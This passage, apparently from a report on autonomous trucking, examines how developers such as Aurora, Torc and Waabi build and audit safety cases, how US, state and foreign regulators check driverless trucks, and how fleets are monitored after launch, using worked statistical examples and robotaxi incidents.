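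The result depends heavily on *b*. A sceptic might count the same tests as only 300,000 miles, since the simulator has never been checked against severe crashes. The bound after 500,000 clean miles would then be 3.75 per million, more than four times the company's figure. An overconfident company might instead count its tests as 100 million clean miles. An injury crash in the first 500,000 miles of driving would then raise its bound only from 0.03 to 0.05 per million, and it would still conclude that its truck was about eight times safer than human drivers.

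The company should therefore fix *b* before launch and publish it along with results for a much smaller value. It can also check whether the same tests correctly predicted more frequent events, such as minor collisions in the first million miles. Correct predictions would support the tests in general, but they would not show that the tests predict severe crashes equally well.

### What Waymo's record supports

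Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough that their safety can be estimated by counting crashes. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in November. If comparable human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over this distance, and Waymo would have about 194. Allowing for chance variation in a count of 194, the true reduction would be between about 79% and 85%.

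With a record this large, the choice of baseline affects the result more than chance does. If the correct human rate were 3 per million instead of 4, the reduction would be 76%. Because Waymo did the analysis itself, outsiders should examine the choice of baseline most closely, but no plausible error in it would eliminate an advantage this large.

The record is much less informative about deaths. The United States had 1.19 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven by vehicles of all kinds in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026). At that rate, only about three people would have died if human drivers had covered Waymo's distance, and probably fewer on slow city streets.

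Waymo's result shows that an automated system can cause far fewer injuries than human drivers where it operates, which makes the goal more plausible for trucks. It is not evidence about any particular truck, because the robotaxis are cars with different software and sensors, and they drive mostly in cities. Nearly all the crashes in Wiacek's analysis involved light vehicles, and the average speed limit at the crash sites was 30 mph, so a robotaxi rarely needs the detection range of a highway truck.

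The same distance would also give a less precise estimate for trucks. Human truck drivers would have about 99 injury crashes in 270 million miles. A driverless fleet with 82% fewer would have 18, but because of chance variation, the true reduction could be anywhere from 71% to 89%. Aurora's half-million miles are less than a five-hundredth of that distance.

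## Building the safety case and having it checked

Half a million miles without an attributed collision cannot show that a truck is as safe as one with a human driver. A developer therefore has to decide whether to launch based on many kinds of partial evidence, which engineers combine in a safety case. The safety case first has to convince the company's leaders, but truck makers, auditors and some governments now want to examine it too.

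### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that may turn out to be false, such as "the truck stops at red lights". Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as a test report or a maintenance record. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, and authors often leave it out. Suppose a company backs its claim about red lights with a report of 5,000 correct stops. The report alone shows only that the truck made those stops, so the company must also explain why they represent the lights on the truck's route, including lights that hang from wires and lights with the sun behind them.

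Engineers cannot test a claim as broad as "the truck is safe", so they break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. In October 2025 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice for these lowest-level claims. *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025) explains that the practice works with either of the two usual ways of drawing a safety case. Claims-Argument-Evidence shows claims, arguments and evidence as linked boxes. Goal Structuring Notation uses different names for these elements and adds separate boxes for context and assumptions.

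A safety claim holds only for a stated truck, software release and place. Kodiak's driverless runs in the Permian Basin, for example, were not enough to complete its safety argument for interstates.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600 is the main American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) says that it covers the vehicle, the infrastructure around it and the company's processes. Its topics include testing, the qualification of tools such as simulators, and safety culture. The standard is largely a long list of subjects that the safety case must address, so a team is less likely to overlook a hazard.

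UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, gives the example of mud on a sensor. The safety case would describe how perception, braking, steering and the fallback system respond, along with the engineers' timing assumptions, the evidence supporting the response and the remaining risk. A 2023 update added guidance for trucks. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles, so two companies can follow it and accept very different risks.

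ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of the driving system itself. It provides risk criteria and validation measures, and also covers cybersecurity and monitoring after launch. A developer can plan its engineering work with ISO/TS 5083 and use UL 4600 to look for gaps in the resulting safety argument. US law requires neither, but Mudunuri and colleagues recommend using both because the standards for functional safety and SOTIF are not sufficient for highly automated vehicles.

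### One branch, from the claim to the test results

A safety case might claim that "the truck avoids stopped vehicles at night" on I-45 at up to 65 mph. "Avoids" is too vague to test, so the team replaces it with an illustrative limit of one collision in 10,000 encounters. It argues that a collision requires at least one of three failures: perception reports the vehicle too late, the planner responds badly, or the truck brakes less than expected. The team limits these failures to 1 in 20,000, 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 40,000 encounters respectively, which add up to 1 in 10,000. The overall limit still holds if the failures are related, because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of their individual chances.

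Perception must report a vehicle ahead by the time it is 180 metres away. At 65 mph, a truck braking at 3 m/s² needs about 184 metres to stop, including 20 metres it travels before perception reports the vehicle. It needs about 164 metres after the report, so a report at 180 metres leaves a margin of about 16 metres.

The test results in this table are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
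|---|---|---|---|
| Perception leaves no more than 1 in 20,000 stopped vehicles unreported at 180 m | 62,000 recorded night encounters without a miss | Vehicles on the shoulder look like vehicles in the lane | Few of the vehicles were dark and unlit |
| The planner fails to avoid no more than 1 in 40,000 reported vehicles | 150,000 simulated encounters without a collision | Simulated traffic and perception errors are realistic | Nobody has checked the simulator against a real emergency |
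| The truck brakes at less than 3 m/s² in no more than 1 in 40,000 hard stops | Full-brake stops on wet and dry tracks; brake checks before each trip | The fleet's brakes match those of the test trucks | A brake may fail between checks |

Because perception is learned, its branch of the safety case also needs claims about data. The team has to show that no test recording appeared in the training data, that labellers found every stopped vehicle, and that the trucks carry the same software release and sensors as in the test. A reviewer has to examine the data because a neural network has no readable rule for what counts as a vehicle.

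The network had no misses in 62,000 encounters, but a reviewer should ask how many different vehicles those encounters involved. If the encounters were all independent, the miss rate would be below about 1 in 20,700 with 95% confidence, and the perception claim would pass. If the fleet kept passing the same breakdowns and recorded only 9,000 vehicles, the evidence is closer to 9,000 independent tests, because a network that misses a vehicle once will probably miss it again. The bound is then about 1 in 3,000, and the claim fails.

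Even if 600 of the encounters involved a dark vehicle without lights and perception detected them all, its miss rate for such vehicles could still be 1 in 200. If they make up 1% of stopped vehicles, they alone could account for 1 miss in 20,000 encounters, which would use up perception's whole allowance.

The team can collect data on more vehicles or stage unlit black cars at many places. It can also narrow the claim to a lower speed at night, which would give perception much more time. After perception reports a vehicle, the truck needs about 101 metres to stop from 50 mph, compared with 164 metres from 65 mph. Or the team can drive only by day until it has the evidence, as Aurora did at first. Whatever the team chooses, the safety case should record the remaining doubt and the name of the person who accepted it.

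### How Aurora closes claims and decides to launch

Aurora keeps one general framework and selects the claims that apply to each kind of operation. Driving with an operator behind the wheel involved about 200 claims, driving without one almost 500, and driverless trucks that customers own and operate about 550, according to Aurora (2022). Each claim goes to a team, which follows four steps:

1. The team writes a "definition of done", which states what evidence would satisfy the claim.
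2. Staff from across the company gather that evidence, such as road results, simulations and records of duplicated hardware.
3. Safety Case Leads, who specialise in this work, assess the evidence and can demand more.
4. The claim closes when the evidence meets the definition.

The order of these steps matters because a team that sets its pass mark after seeing the results can always choose one it meets. In the stopped-vehicle example, a good definition of done would have required 60,000 different vehicles rather than just 60,000 encounters, as a loose one would.

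Every quarter, the Safety Review Board, made up of senior leaders, hears which findings and assumptions remain open. It can approve an operation, attach conditions or postpone it.

The launch decision also draws on a review of the truck's commercial performance and another of business and legal questions. Senior staff from several departments then re-examine the evidence, with chief executive Chris Urmson as the accountable executive. Aurora rehearsed the whole process several times before its launch to avoid reaching a "go" by mistake. The process makes a named person responsible, but the people who judge the remaining risk also know what a delay would cost.

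Aurora launched in stages. It reduced the crew from two operators to one, which tested remote assistance, then planned to run an empty truck with no driver before carrying customers' loads. It also planned to begin with a single truck. Small stages limit the harm if the safety case is wrong. If the true rate were one injury crash per million miles, nearly three times the human rate, a single truck driving 225,000 miles a year would have about a 2% chance of such a crash in its first month, while a fleet of 200 trucks would average almost four crashes in the same period.

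### Why 97% closed is not 97% safe

Aurora's Autonomy Readiness Measure, which tracks progress towards closing the safety case, stood at 97% at the end of October 2024, six months before the launch. Like Kodiak's 99%, it measures how much work is finished. If a safety case had 500 claims and the measure counted them equally, 97% would leave 15 open. The danger would depend on whether those claims concerned, for example, training records or stopping for vehicles at night.

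The percentage of closed claims can also fall because the company has learned more. If engineers discover a hazard that requires ten new claims, 485 closed claims out of 500 (97%) become 485 out of 510 (95%). This gives a manager who has promised investors a rising percentage a reason not to look for new hazards.

Even when 100% of claims are closed, some may be wrong, because closing a claim means only that reviewers accepted its evidence. If each of 500 closed claims independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, there would be a 39% chance that at least one was. Many false claims would never cause a crash, so the 39% is not a probability of harm. Estimating the probability of harm requires crash rates, such as the bounds from accident-free miles and the failure rates in the stopped-vehicle branch.

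As another measure of readiness, Aurora reported at the same time that more than 80% of its commercial loads between Dallas and Houston needed no on-site support, and that it expected about 90% at launch. This figure measures reliability, since on-site support includes replacing burst tyres, and a truck that never needed help could still be unsafe.

### How other developers build their cases

PlusAI has published the top three levels of its framework, which has five pillars: Understand, Design, Develop, Prove and Deploy. The framework's main claim is that the system is "engineered, tested, and validated to meet best practice standards for public road deployment". This is weaker than Aurora's claim that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". A truck can meet every current standard and still be dangerous if the standards are incomplete, as they probably are for a system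 built on end-to-end models.

Torc divides its safety case into the engineering of the truck, its operation and the company's safety culture. Its chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, is accountable for the whole case. An outside assessor reviews the framework, the arguments and the evidence for each claim, and Torc will not launch without the assessor's endorsement. This is the strongest commitment to an outside check among these companies. Its value depends on who the assessor is and whether the public learns about any objections.

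At Waabi, a Safety Committee makes all safety decisions and signs off on the product. Waabi's *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023) makes four claims for driverless operation: that the service improves traffic safety as it grows, that it is at least as reliable as a human-driven fleet, that experts guide it through established processes, and that the company has tested it thoroughly in simulation and the real world. The first claim is ambitious because nobody can measure an effect on traffic safety before a large fleet has driven for years.

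Waabi also sets its targets according to the exposure it wants to approve, so a deployment with a maximum number of miles needs less evidence than an unlimited one, which is reasonable for a staged launch. But Waabi does not count unknown hazards as "reasonably expectable events", and it requires only critical, likely or reasonably expectable events to be controllable or tolerable. A load of windmill blades that no engineer had considered would probably fall outside the case. A better case would include an estimate of how often such events occur, for example from the number of event types seen only once.

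The percentages that Kodiak has published make its progress easy to follow, but they don't show what evidence it required for each claim.

### How a safety case can mislead its authors

Engineers supporting a claim tend to look for evidence that it is true. For a claim about detecting stopped vehicles, a team might collect thousands of successful detections. A sceptic would run slower, more powerful software on old recordings to find vehicles the truck missed. Some companies ask reviewers to write down reasons why a claim could be false, known as defeaters, and keep each one open until somebody answers it. For the stopped-vehicle claim, one defeater would be that the vehicle is just beyond the crest of a hill.

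The best-known warning about safety cases comes from aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the aircraft had a safety case, but the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long record. The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser still accepted the work.

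Evidence can also look more varied than it is. Suppose three reports support the same claim, and each has a 5% chance of being misleading. If the reports are independent, the chance that all three are misleading is 1 in 8,000. If they all come from one simulator and share its errors, the chance is 1 in 20, and a fourth report from that simulator would not lower it.

A reviewer can check for this by listing the simulator release, dataset and labelling team behind each piece of evidence, then removing one of them and seeing which claims still have support. In the stopped-vehicle branch, removing the simulator leaves the planner claim without support. Track tests with a soft dummy vehicle would give it some independent support, although with far fewer runs than simulation.

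### Paccar and the observer

Within three weeks of Aurora's first driverless run in April 2025, the truck maker Paccar asked for a person in the driver's seat because its trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora said its testing and safety case showed that nobody needed to be there, but it agreed to the request.

The disagreement does not show that Aurora's case was wrong, because Paccar had its own reputation and liability to protect and published no evidence that the parts were unsafe. But every developer that uses another company's truck relies on that company's engineering. Waabi's document explicitly relies on the standards that the maker used to certify the base vehicle. A complete safety case therefore needs a claim that the truck's parts are suitable for driverless operation, and the maker has to agree.

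### The Edge Case audit

In June 2026 Aurora and Edge Case, an engineering firm that assesses autonomous systems, announced the results of a three-month audit of Aurora's safety case. Aurora had hired the firm in the first quarter of the year. The auditors reviewed the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that they chose themselves. They compared the case with UL 4600, ISO 26262, NHTSA guidance and industry best practices, and concluded that it was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

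According to *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, the companies consider the audit one of the first independent evaluations of an entire safety case. It is better evidence than Aurora's own assurances, because outsiders had access to internal documents and chose what to examine. But a well-structured, well-maintained case can still contain a false claim, and reviewing a test report is different from repeating the test. The announcement also describes the system as ready for "America's highways", a much stronger claim than the auditors' conclusion.

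The announcement does not include the audit report, the number of claims in the sample or any weaknesses that the auditors found. The number matters because a small sample can miss badly supported claims. If 28 of 500 claims were badly supported, a random sample of 50 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. An auditor can do better by concentrating on the most dangerous claims, but readers would need to know which ones those were.

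Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. The announcement discloses this and states that Urmson is not involved in selecting projects or in "reviewing or influencing report content". Even if Urmson took no part, Edge Case was auditing a client run by one of its own directors. Nothing suggests that this changed the findings, but an assessor without the connection would have made the audit more convincing. Torc has a milder version of the same problem, because it names Edge Case among its outside evaluators and is also the first announced customer for Guardian, Edge Case's safety software.

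The audit also took place about a year after driverless service began, so it could not have stopped the launch. Torc's rule requires an outside review before launch.

### Federal checks in the United States

No federal agency approves a truck's driving software before launch. NHTSA sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and issues recalls, but the standards are "primarily designed around human-driven vehicles", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and a conventional tractor with a steering wheel and pedals can meet the standards whether or not its software can detect a stopped car. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which granted the exemption for warning beacons, oversees trucking companies and the maintenance of their vehicles.

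Federal scrutiny therefore comes mostly after launch. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The agency treated the problem as a functional insufficiency in the vehicles rather than a rare edge case. A review before launch might have required evidence of how the vehicles respond to flares and flashing lights.

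NHTSA has begun work on a performance standard and announced the rulemaking in March 2026. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the rule must be practicable and stated in objective terms. At the end of July 2026 the agency added A2SCEND, a three-year, $5 million project with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia to gather data for the standard, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

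NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies" that vehicles must demonstrate, according to an agenda entry quoted by the law firm Sidley. Objective tests work well for brakes, because an inspector can measure stopping distance, but they are less informative for learned software, which a developer can train on a published test until the truck passes. A federal test could exclude poor systems, but a company would still need a safety case for situations the test does not cover.

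Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP in June. Under this voluntary programme, outside assessors would have reviewed developers' safety processes. The Department of Transportation's national strategy of 3 September creates no binding duties, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*.

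Congress has considered making the safety case a legal requirement for trucks. The BUILD America 250 Act would give the department two years to write a performance standard. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, a manufacturer would then certify its own truck, using a safety case to show that the truck was at least as safe as a human-driven one. The case would have to cover the ODD, a hazard analysis, cybersecurity and abilities such as recognising school buses.

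A House committee passed the bill in May 2026, but the full House never voted on it, and it will probably have to wait for the new Congress in 2027, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee, does not want to start from scratch. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that the campaign group Transportation for America wants the House to abandon the bill, mostly because of its road spending. Critics also object that it would speed the rollout of untested automated vehicles.

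### Texas and California

Texas began enforcing its authorisation rule on 28 May 2026. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the applicant acknowledges a written statement that the vehicle can obey traffic law, records data, complies with federal law, can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails, and is registered and insured. TxDMV does not list a safety case, test results or a minimum mileage among the requirements. The authorisation is free and does not expire.

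The state can restrict or revoke an authorisation if a vehicle's operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. The company first gets time to correct the problem, and it can appeal. If the state does not hold a requested hearing within 60 days, the company gets its authorisation back. Members of the public can submit complaints online, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Complaints may expose a truck that drives badly, but only once it is already on public roads.

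California requires much more before launch. It lifted its ban on heavy automated trucks on 28 April 2026, when the state approved new rules (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Heavy trucks need at least 500,000 test miles in each phase (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). The company must also describe its safety case, which the state reviews, possibly with outside experts (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*).

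The mileage requirement would expose a very bad system but can't show that a system is as safe as human drivers. Reviewing the safety case could be the stronger check if the state has staff or advisers who can challenge the evidence.

Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August, which allow testing only with a safety driver. Days earlier, the Teamsters union had asked a court to repeal the rules, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). The union argues that the state failed to study the economic effects properly or to weigh the risk to other road users.

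### Rules outside the United States

The UN regulation adopted on 24 June 2026 has a companion, a global technical regulation for countries that do not use the UN approval system. The United States, China, Japan and Europe voted for the global regulation. NHTSA's summary of the draft lists a safety management system, a valid safety case, credible test environments and monitoring after launch. Because it voted in favour, the United States must put the text through its own rulemaking process, but it does not have to adopt the text unchanged.

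In Europe, unlike in the United States, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before sale. European Union rules from 2022 allow the approval of fully automated vehicles, including trucks that run between fixed hubs, but national governments decide where they may operate. Since November 2023, China has run a national pilot in which ministries approve automated vehicles and the areas where they drive before the vehicles enter service.

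| Place | Check before a driverless heavy truck enters service | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The maker certifies the vehicle; nobody approves the driving software | Performance rulemaking at an early stage; truck bill stalled |
| Texas | Authorisation based on the company's own statement | In force, enforced since 28 May |
| California | Two phases of test miles and a review of the safety case | Rules approved; the Teamsters sued in August |
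| European Union | Type approval, then national permission to operate | In force since 2022 |
| UN regulation | Safety management system, safety case and tests | Adopted in June; countries must still apply it |
| China | Government approval within a pilot | Pilot running; the vote in June did not itself change Chinese law |

### The dispute over secrecy

Some developers publish their top-level safety claims but not most of the supporting evidence. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, told the government in March that policy should not rest on "unverified assurances from industry", according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*. Land Line's *Texas going big with autonomous infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the association demanded mandatory data transparency in an earlier letter to a Senate committee.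 Its president, Todd Spencer, has accused the industry of fighting "tooth and nail" against even minimal accountability, according to Land Line. The association's members may lose work to driverless trucks, but that does not weaken the request for data.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600 and co-founded Edge Case, has long criticised companies that expect public trust without independent checks. He also argues that a lower average crash rate is not enough, because a vehicle may shift risk onto a vulnerable group. Suppose that over the same distance, human truckers kill 100 people, five of them standing beside broken-down cars, and driverless trucks kill 50, ten of them beside broken-down cars. Deaths among stranded motorists would double even though total deaths halved. A safety case built only on a comparison with the average human driver, as the bill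 in Congress might allow, could miss that increase.

Developers reply that they are already more open than critics suggest. Beuse points out that Aurora published its framework years ago, helped write the industry's best practice, and has closed safety cases for several releases. Torc accepts that "industry self-assessment isn't enough". NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, defends the federal approach as a balance, with strong enforcement while the agency writes performance requirements.

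Companies also have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since raw test data would help competitors, but that does not justify withholding everything. A developer could give the full case to a regulator in confidence, as California's rules allow, and publish the list of claims, the pass mark for each, the risks its leaders accepted and the auditor's objections.

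## Monitoring the trucks after launch and approving changes

A safety case covers one software release on specified roads, and both soon change. Since launching driverless service in April 2025, Aurora has changed its routes, weather limits, sensors and trucks. A developer therefore has to check whether the safety case's claims still hold on the road and decide how much new evidence each change requires.

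### Tying indicators to claims

A safety performance indicator is useful only if a change in it casts doubt on a particular claim. Many claims concern events too rare to measure reliably. If the claim is that perception misses at most 1 stopped vehicle in 20,000, a small fleet could run for years before anyone noticed that the rate had doubled. Engineers therefore track a more common problem that should increase first, such as late detections of stopped vehicles.

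| Claim | Indicator | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Perception reports stopped vehicles by 250 m in 99% of encounters | Share reported later than that | A misaligned sensor, or a type of vehicle the network handles badly |
| The truck can brake at 3 m/s² | Deceleration achieved for each brake command | Worn brakes, or wrong estimates of the load |
| The truck stays inside its ODD | Trips on which rain passed the limit before the truck responded | Poor forecasts, or a weak onboard check |
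| The backup systems work | Overdue or failed backup tests | Maintenance falling behind the size of the fleet |

Aurora tracks its trucks' reaction times and distance from other road users, along with measures of the company, such as inspection results and safety culture. Its safety report gives no thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how much these measures would have to change before the company acted.

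### Setting a threshold for hard braking

Aurora uses hard braking as its example of an indicator. One hard stop may be the right response to a surprise, but a rising rate of hard stops suggests that something has changed and should prompt an investigation.

Suppose a fleet has been braking harder than 3 m/s² twice in every 10,000 miles and now drives 100,000 miles a month. The expected count is 20. If the events are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly *k* of them in a month:

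exp(−20) × 20ᵏ/*k*!

The false alarm rate is the total probability of all counts at or above a threshold. Recalculating that total with an expected count of 30 or 40 gives the probability of detecting a real increase to that level.

| Alarm at | False alarm, rate unchanged | Alarm if the rate rises by half | Alarm if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 events | 11% | 79% | 99% |
| 30 events | 2.2% | 52% | 96% |
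| 34 events | 0.3% | 26% | 85% |

A threshold of 30 gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A company with 20 independent indicators set this way would get a false alarm roughly every two months, and its staff might start to dismiss alarms.

Detecting slow increases requires a longer window. Counts of 27 and 28 in successive months would not trigger the alarm, but their total of 55 has only a 1.4% chance of occurring when the expected total is 40. The alarm should also trigger on unusually low counts, because a truck that fails to detect objects does not brake for them. If nothing has changed, a month has about a 2% chance of having 11 or fewer events.

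The expected count has to change with the fleet's routes. If 40% of the miles move to a busier road where hard braking is twice as common, the expected count rises to 28. The old threshold of 30 would then raise an alarm in 38% of months, even if the software were no worse.

When the count crosses the threshold, engineers should first check that nobody has changed the way the trucks log braking. They can then sort the events by truck, route and software release. Ten extra events on one truck suggest a mechanical fault, while a rise across the fleet after an update points to the software. The company should decide in advance what it will do during the investigation, such as halt an update, lower speeds or park the trucks. Aurora's grounding policy, written for its test fleet, lets any employee report a problem that might justify grounding.

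### Why a retrained model needs new evidence

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 encounters with other vehicles. The old perception software reports 100 of them late, and a retrained version reports 60 late, which is 40% fewer. But among the 200 encounters with motorcycles, late reports have risen from 2 to 8, a fourfold increase.

A release rule therefore needs a limit for each group that matters and enough examples in each. If the true rate of late reports for motorcycles were still 1%, the chance of 4 or more among 200 motorcycles would be 14%, so a rise from 2 to 4 might be luck. The chance of 8 or more would be about 0.1%. It takes about 300 motorcycles without a late report to show that the rate is below 1%, so a smaller sample with no late reports can also mislead.

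A better detector can also make the truck drive worse. The new version might detect distant cars earlier but estimate their positions less steadily, so a car in the next lane seems to drift towards the truck. A planner tuned to the old detector would then brake for it. Engineers have to repeat the closed-loop tests with the new detector even if the planner hasn't changed.

The team can reuse evidence about anything the change has not affected. After retraining, the brake tests, raw recordings and labels remain valid, but every perception result obtained from those recordings must be regenerated. For a new truck model, evidence about how the planner handles traffic rules still applies, while stopping distances, fault responses and rollover limits need fresh tests. The team should write down why each piece of old evidence still applies, since that reasoning could be wrong.

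### From the test suite to the whole fleet

A regression gate is a set of tests that a new version must pass before it can proceed. The perception regression suite is one, and others cover the planner's fixed rules, simulated traffic and injected faults. Aurora builds automatic checks into its release process, and its Safety Review Board reviews every release decision. Aurora also records the versions of its software, sensor firmware and vehicle computers, so that each truck gets a combination the company has tested.

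Next, engineers can run the new version in shadow mode, in which it receives live sensor data on a working truck and the computer logs what it would have done, while the old version keeps control. If the new software would brake unnecessarily once every 5,000 miles, 100,000 miles in shadow mode should reveal about 20 cases. But this is an open-loop test, so if the new planner would have braked and the truck did not, the rest of the recording no longer shows what that planner would have faced.

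In a staged rollout, a few trucks get the update first. Starting small limits the harm, as it did at Aurora's launch, but a few trucks may not drive enough miles to reveal a bad update. Suppose the update would cause a crash every 200,000 miles on average and each truck drives 600 miles a day. Over two weeks, five trucks would drive 42,000 miles and have an 81% chance of finishing without such a crash. The company should therefore also compare the rates of more frequent events, such as hard braking, between the updated trucks and those on the old version.

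Rollback means returning the fleet to the previous release, which may still contain the fault that the update fixed. If the new release allowed driving in rain, the company also has to withdraw that permission. If no earlier release has been tested on trucks with new sensors, the only safe fallback is to stop driving them.

### How Aurora has extended its service

Each of Aurora's extensions since launch changes what the truck has to perceive or how it has to drive.

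| Extension | Perception | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Night driving, July 2025 | Cameras detect unlit objects later, so lidar and radar matter more | Less time to respond to people and unlit vehicles |
| Fort Worth to El Paso, October 2025 | Dust can cut visibility quickly | When to slow down, pull over or leave the highway |
| Rain, fog and heavy wind, early 2026 | Spray and fog shorten detection range | Longer stopping distances, and gusts that push the trailer sideways |
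| El Paso to Phoenix, early 2026 | New roads, signs and maps | Runs of about 1,000 miles from Fort Worth, in changing weather |
| Dallas to Laredo, March 2026 | Denser scenes in Waco, Austin and San Antonio | More merging and more cut-ins |
| Second-generation sensors, July 2026 | A longer-range lidar produces different data | Lane changes can begin earlier |
| International trucks, July 2026 | Sensors sit on a different cab | Different brakes, steering and weight |

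For night driving, Aurora's *The road never sleeps* (2025) reports that trucks with operators on board had covered 700,000 commercial miles at night since the start of 2023. Engineers also simulated reconstructed truck collisions, as they had before the launch. If a truck meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 10,000 miles, those 700,000 miles include only about 70 such encounters.

To drive to El Paso, Aurora had to validate its truck's behaviour in dust storms. In dense dust, the truck's sensors together reach twice as far as cameras, according to Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). If cameras could see 50 metres, the combined sensors would reach 100 metres, and a truck that plans to brake at 2 m/s² should then drive no faster than about 38 mph. Aurora approved only the westbound direction at first, and the return trip had to wait for the next release. This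 was sensible because the two carriageways have different ramps and face the low sun at different times of day.

That next release added the return trip, the Phoenix route and driving in bad weather at once. Aurora says it ran more than four million tests before approving the release, but the total is hard to interpret without knowing the types of test and the number of failures. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) also describes a new vision model that needs less computing power. Changing several things together makes later problems harder to trace. If hard braking increased, engineers would have to separate the effects of rain, new roads and any new perception software.

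Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that the company approved the Laredo route within six weeks of its first supervised runs there. Even if ten trucks had each driven 600 miles a day throughout, they would have covered only about 250,000 miles, so most of the evidence must have come from other roads. Aurora justifies this by the "self-similarity" of the interstate system, which is plausible for lane markings and signs but weaker for work zones and local traffic. In May, Aurora was still validating its system for heavier rain and the "full spectrum" of complex highway construction, so its first approvals for bad weather and work zones had evidently left out some conditions.

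The second-generation lidar has a range of one kilometre, which a truck at 65 mph covers in 34 seconds. Aurora tested the new hardware on roads, on tracks and in laboratories, and promised to test the International trucks the same way as any other platform. It closed the safety case before launching the trucks and began on the Dallas–Houston route, as Lockridge reports. Starting there was a good choice because the road stayed the same while the sensors and the truck changed.

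Paccar still does not plan to take people out of its trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora bought the International tractors itself and hired Roush, an engineering company, to fit the redundant systems, so it can rely less on a truck maker's approval of the finished vehicle.

The new trucks had driven at most about 60,000 miles by late September, because Aurora's driverless total had risen by only that much since the end of June. Even with no crashes, that distance would rule out only crash rates above about one every 20,000 miles.

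### Robotaxi failures after launch

Robotaxis have driven much farther than driverless trucks, so they offer better evidence of how well companies learn from mistakes on the road.

In December 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those violations came after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, a commentary that favours trucks. The update clearly did not solve the problem, but judging whether it helped would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it.

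Testing the fix would have required many encounters with stopped buses. A car that wrongly passes 1 stopped bus in 200 has a 61% chance of handling 100 of them correctly without any fix. It takes about 600 correct stops in a row to show that the rate has fallen below 1 in 200. A truck that met a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles would have to drive six million miles to make that many stops. Truck developers therefore cannot rely on road driving to confirm such a fix and have to test it with real buses on a track. They will need these tests more as trucks start to serve customers' own sites, which takes them onto more surface streets.

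Waymo's failures at construction closures are more directly relevant to trucks. Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

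Human drivers who misread a road closure mostly do so independently of one another. Cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake at the same place, so a single confusing layout can endanger a road crew several times in one night. A developer should therefore keep the whole fleet off a road after the first such event and investigate afterwards. The commercial risk is also greater for trucks, because Waymo could keep operating on city streets, while a highway trucking business barred from highways would have almost no work left.

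The third case involves Avride, whose cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the agency opened an investigation on 6 May 2026 into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped or slow ones, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA estimated that only 200 vehicles had the system. Avride later issued a recall.

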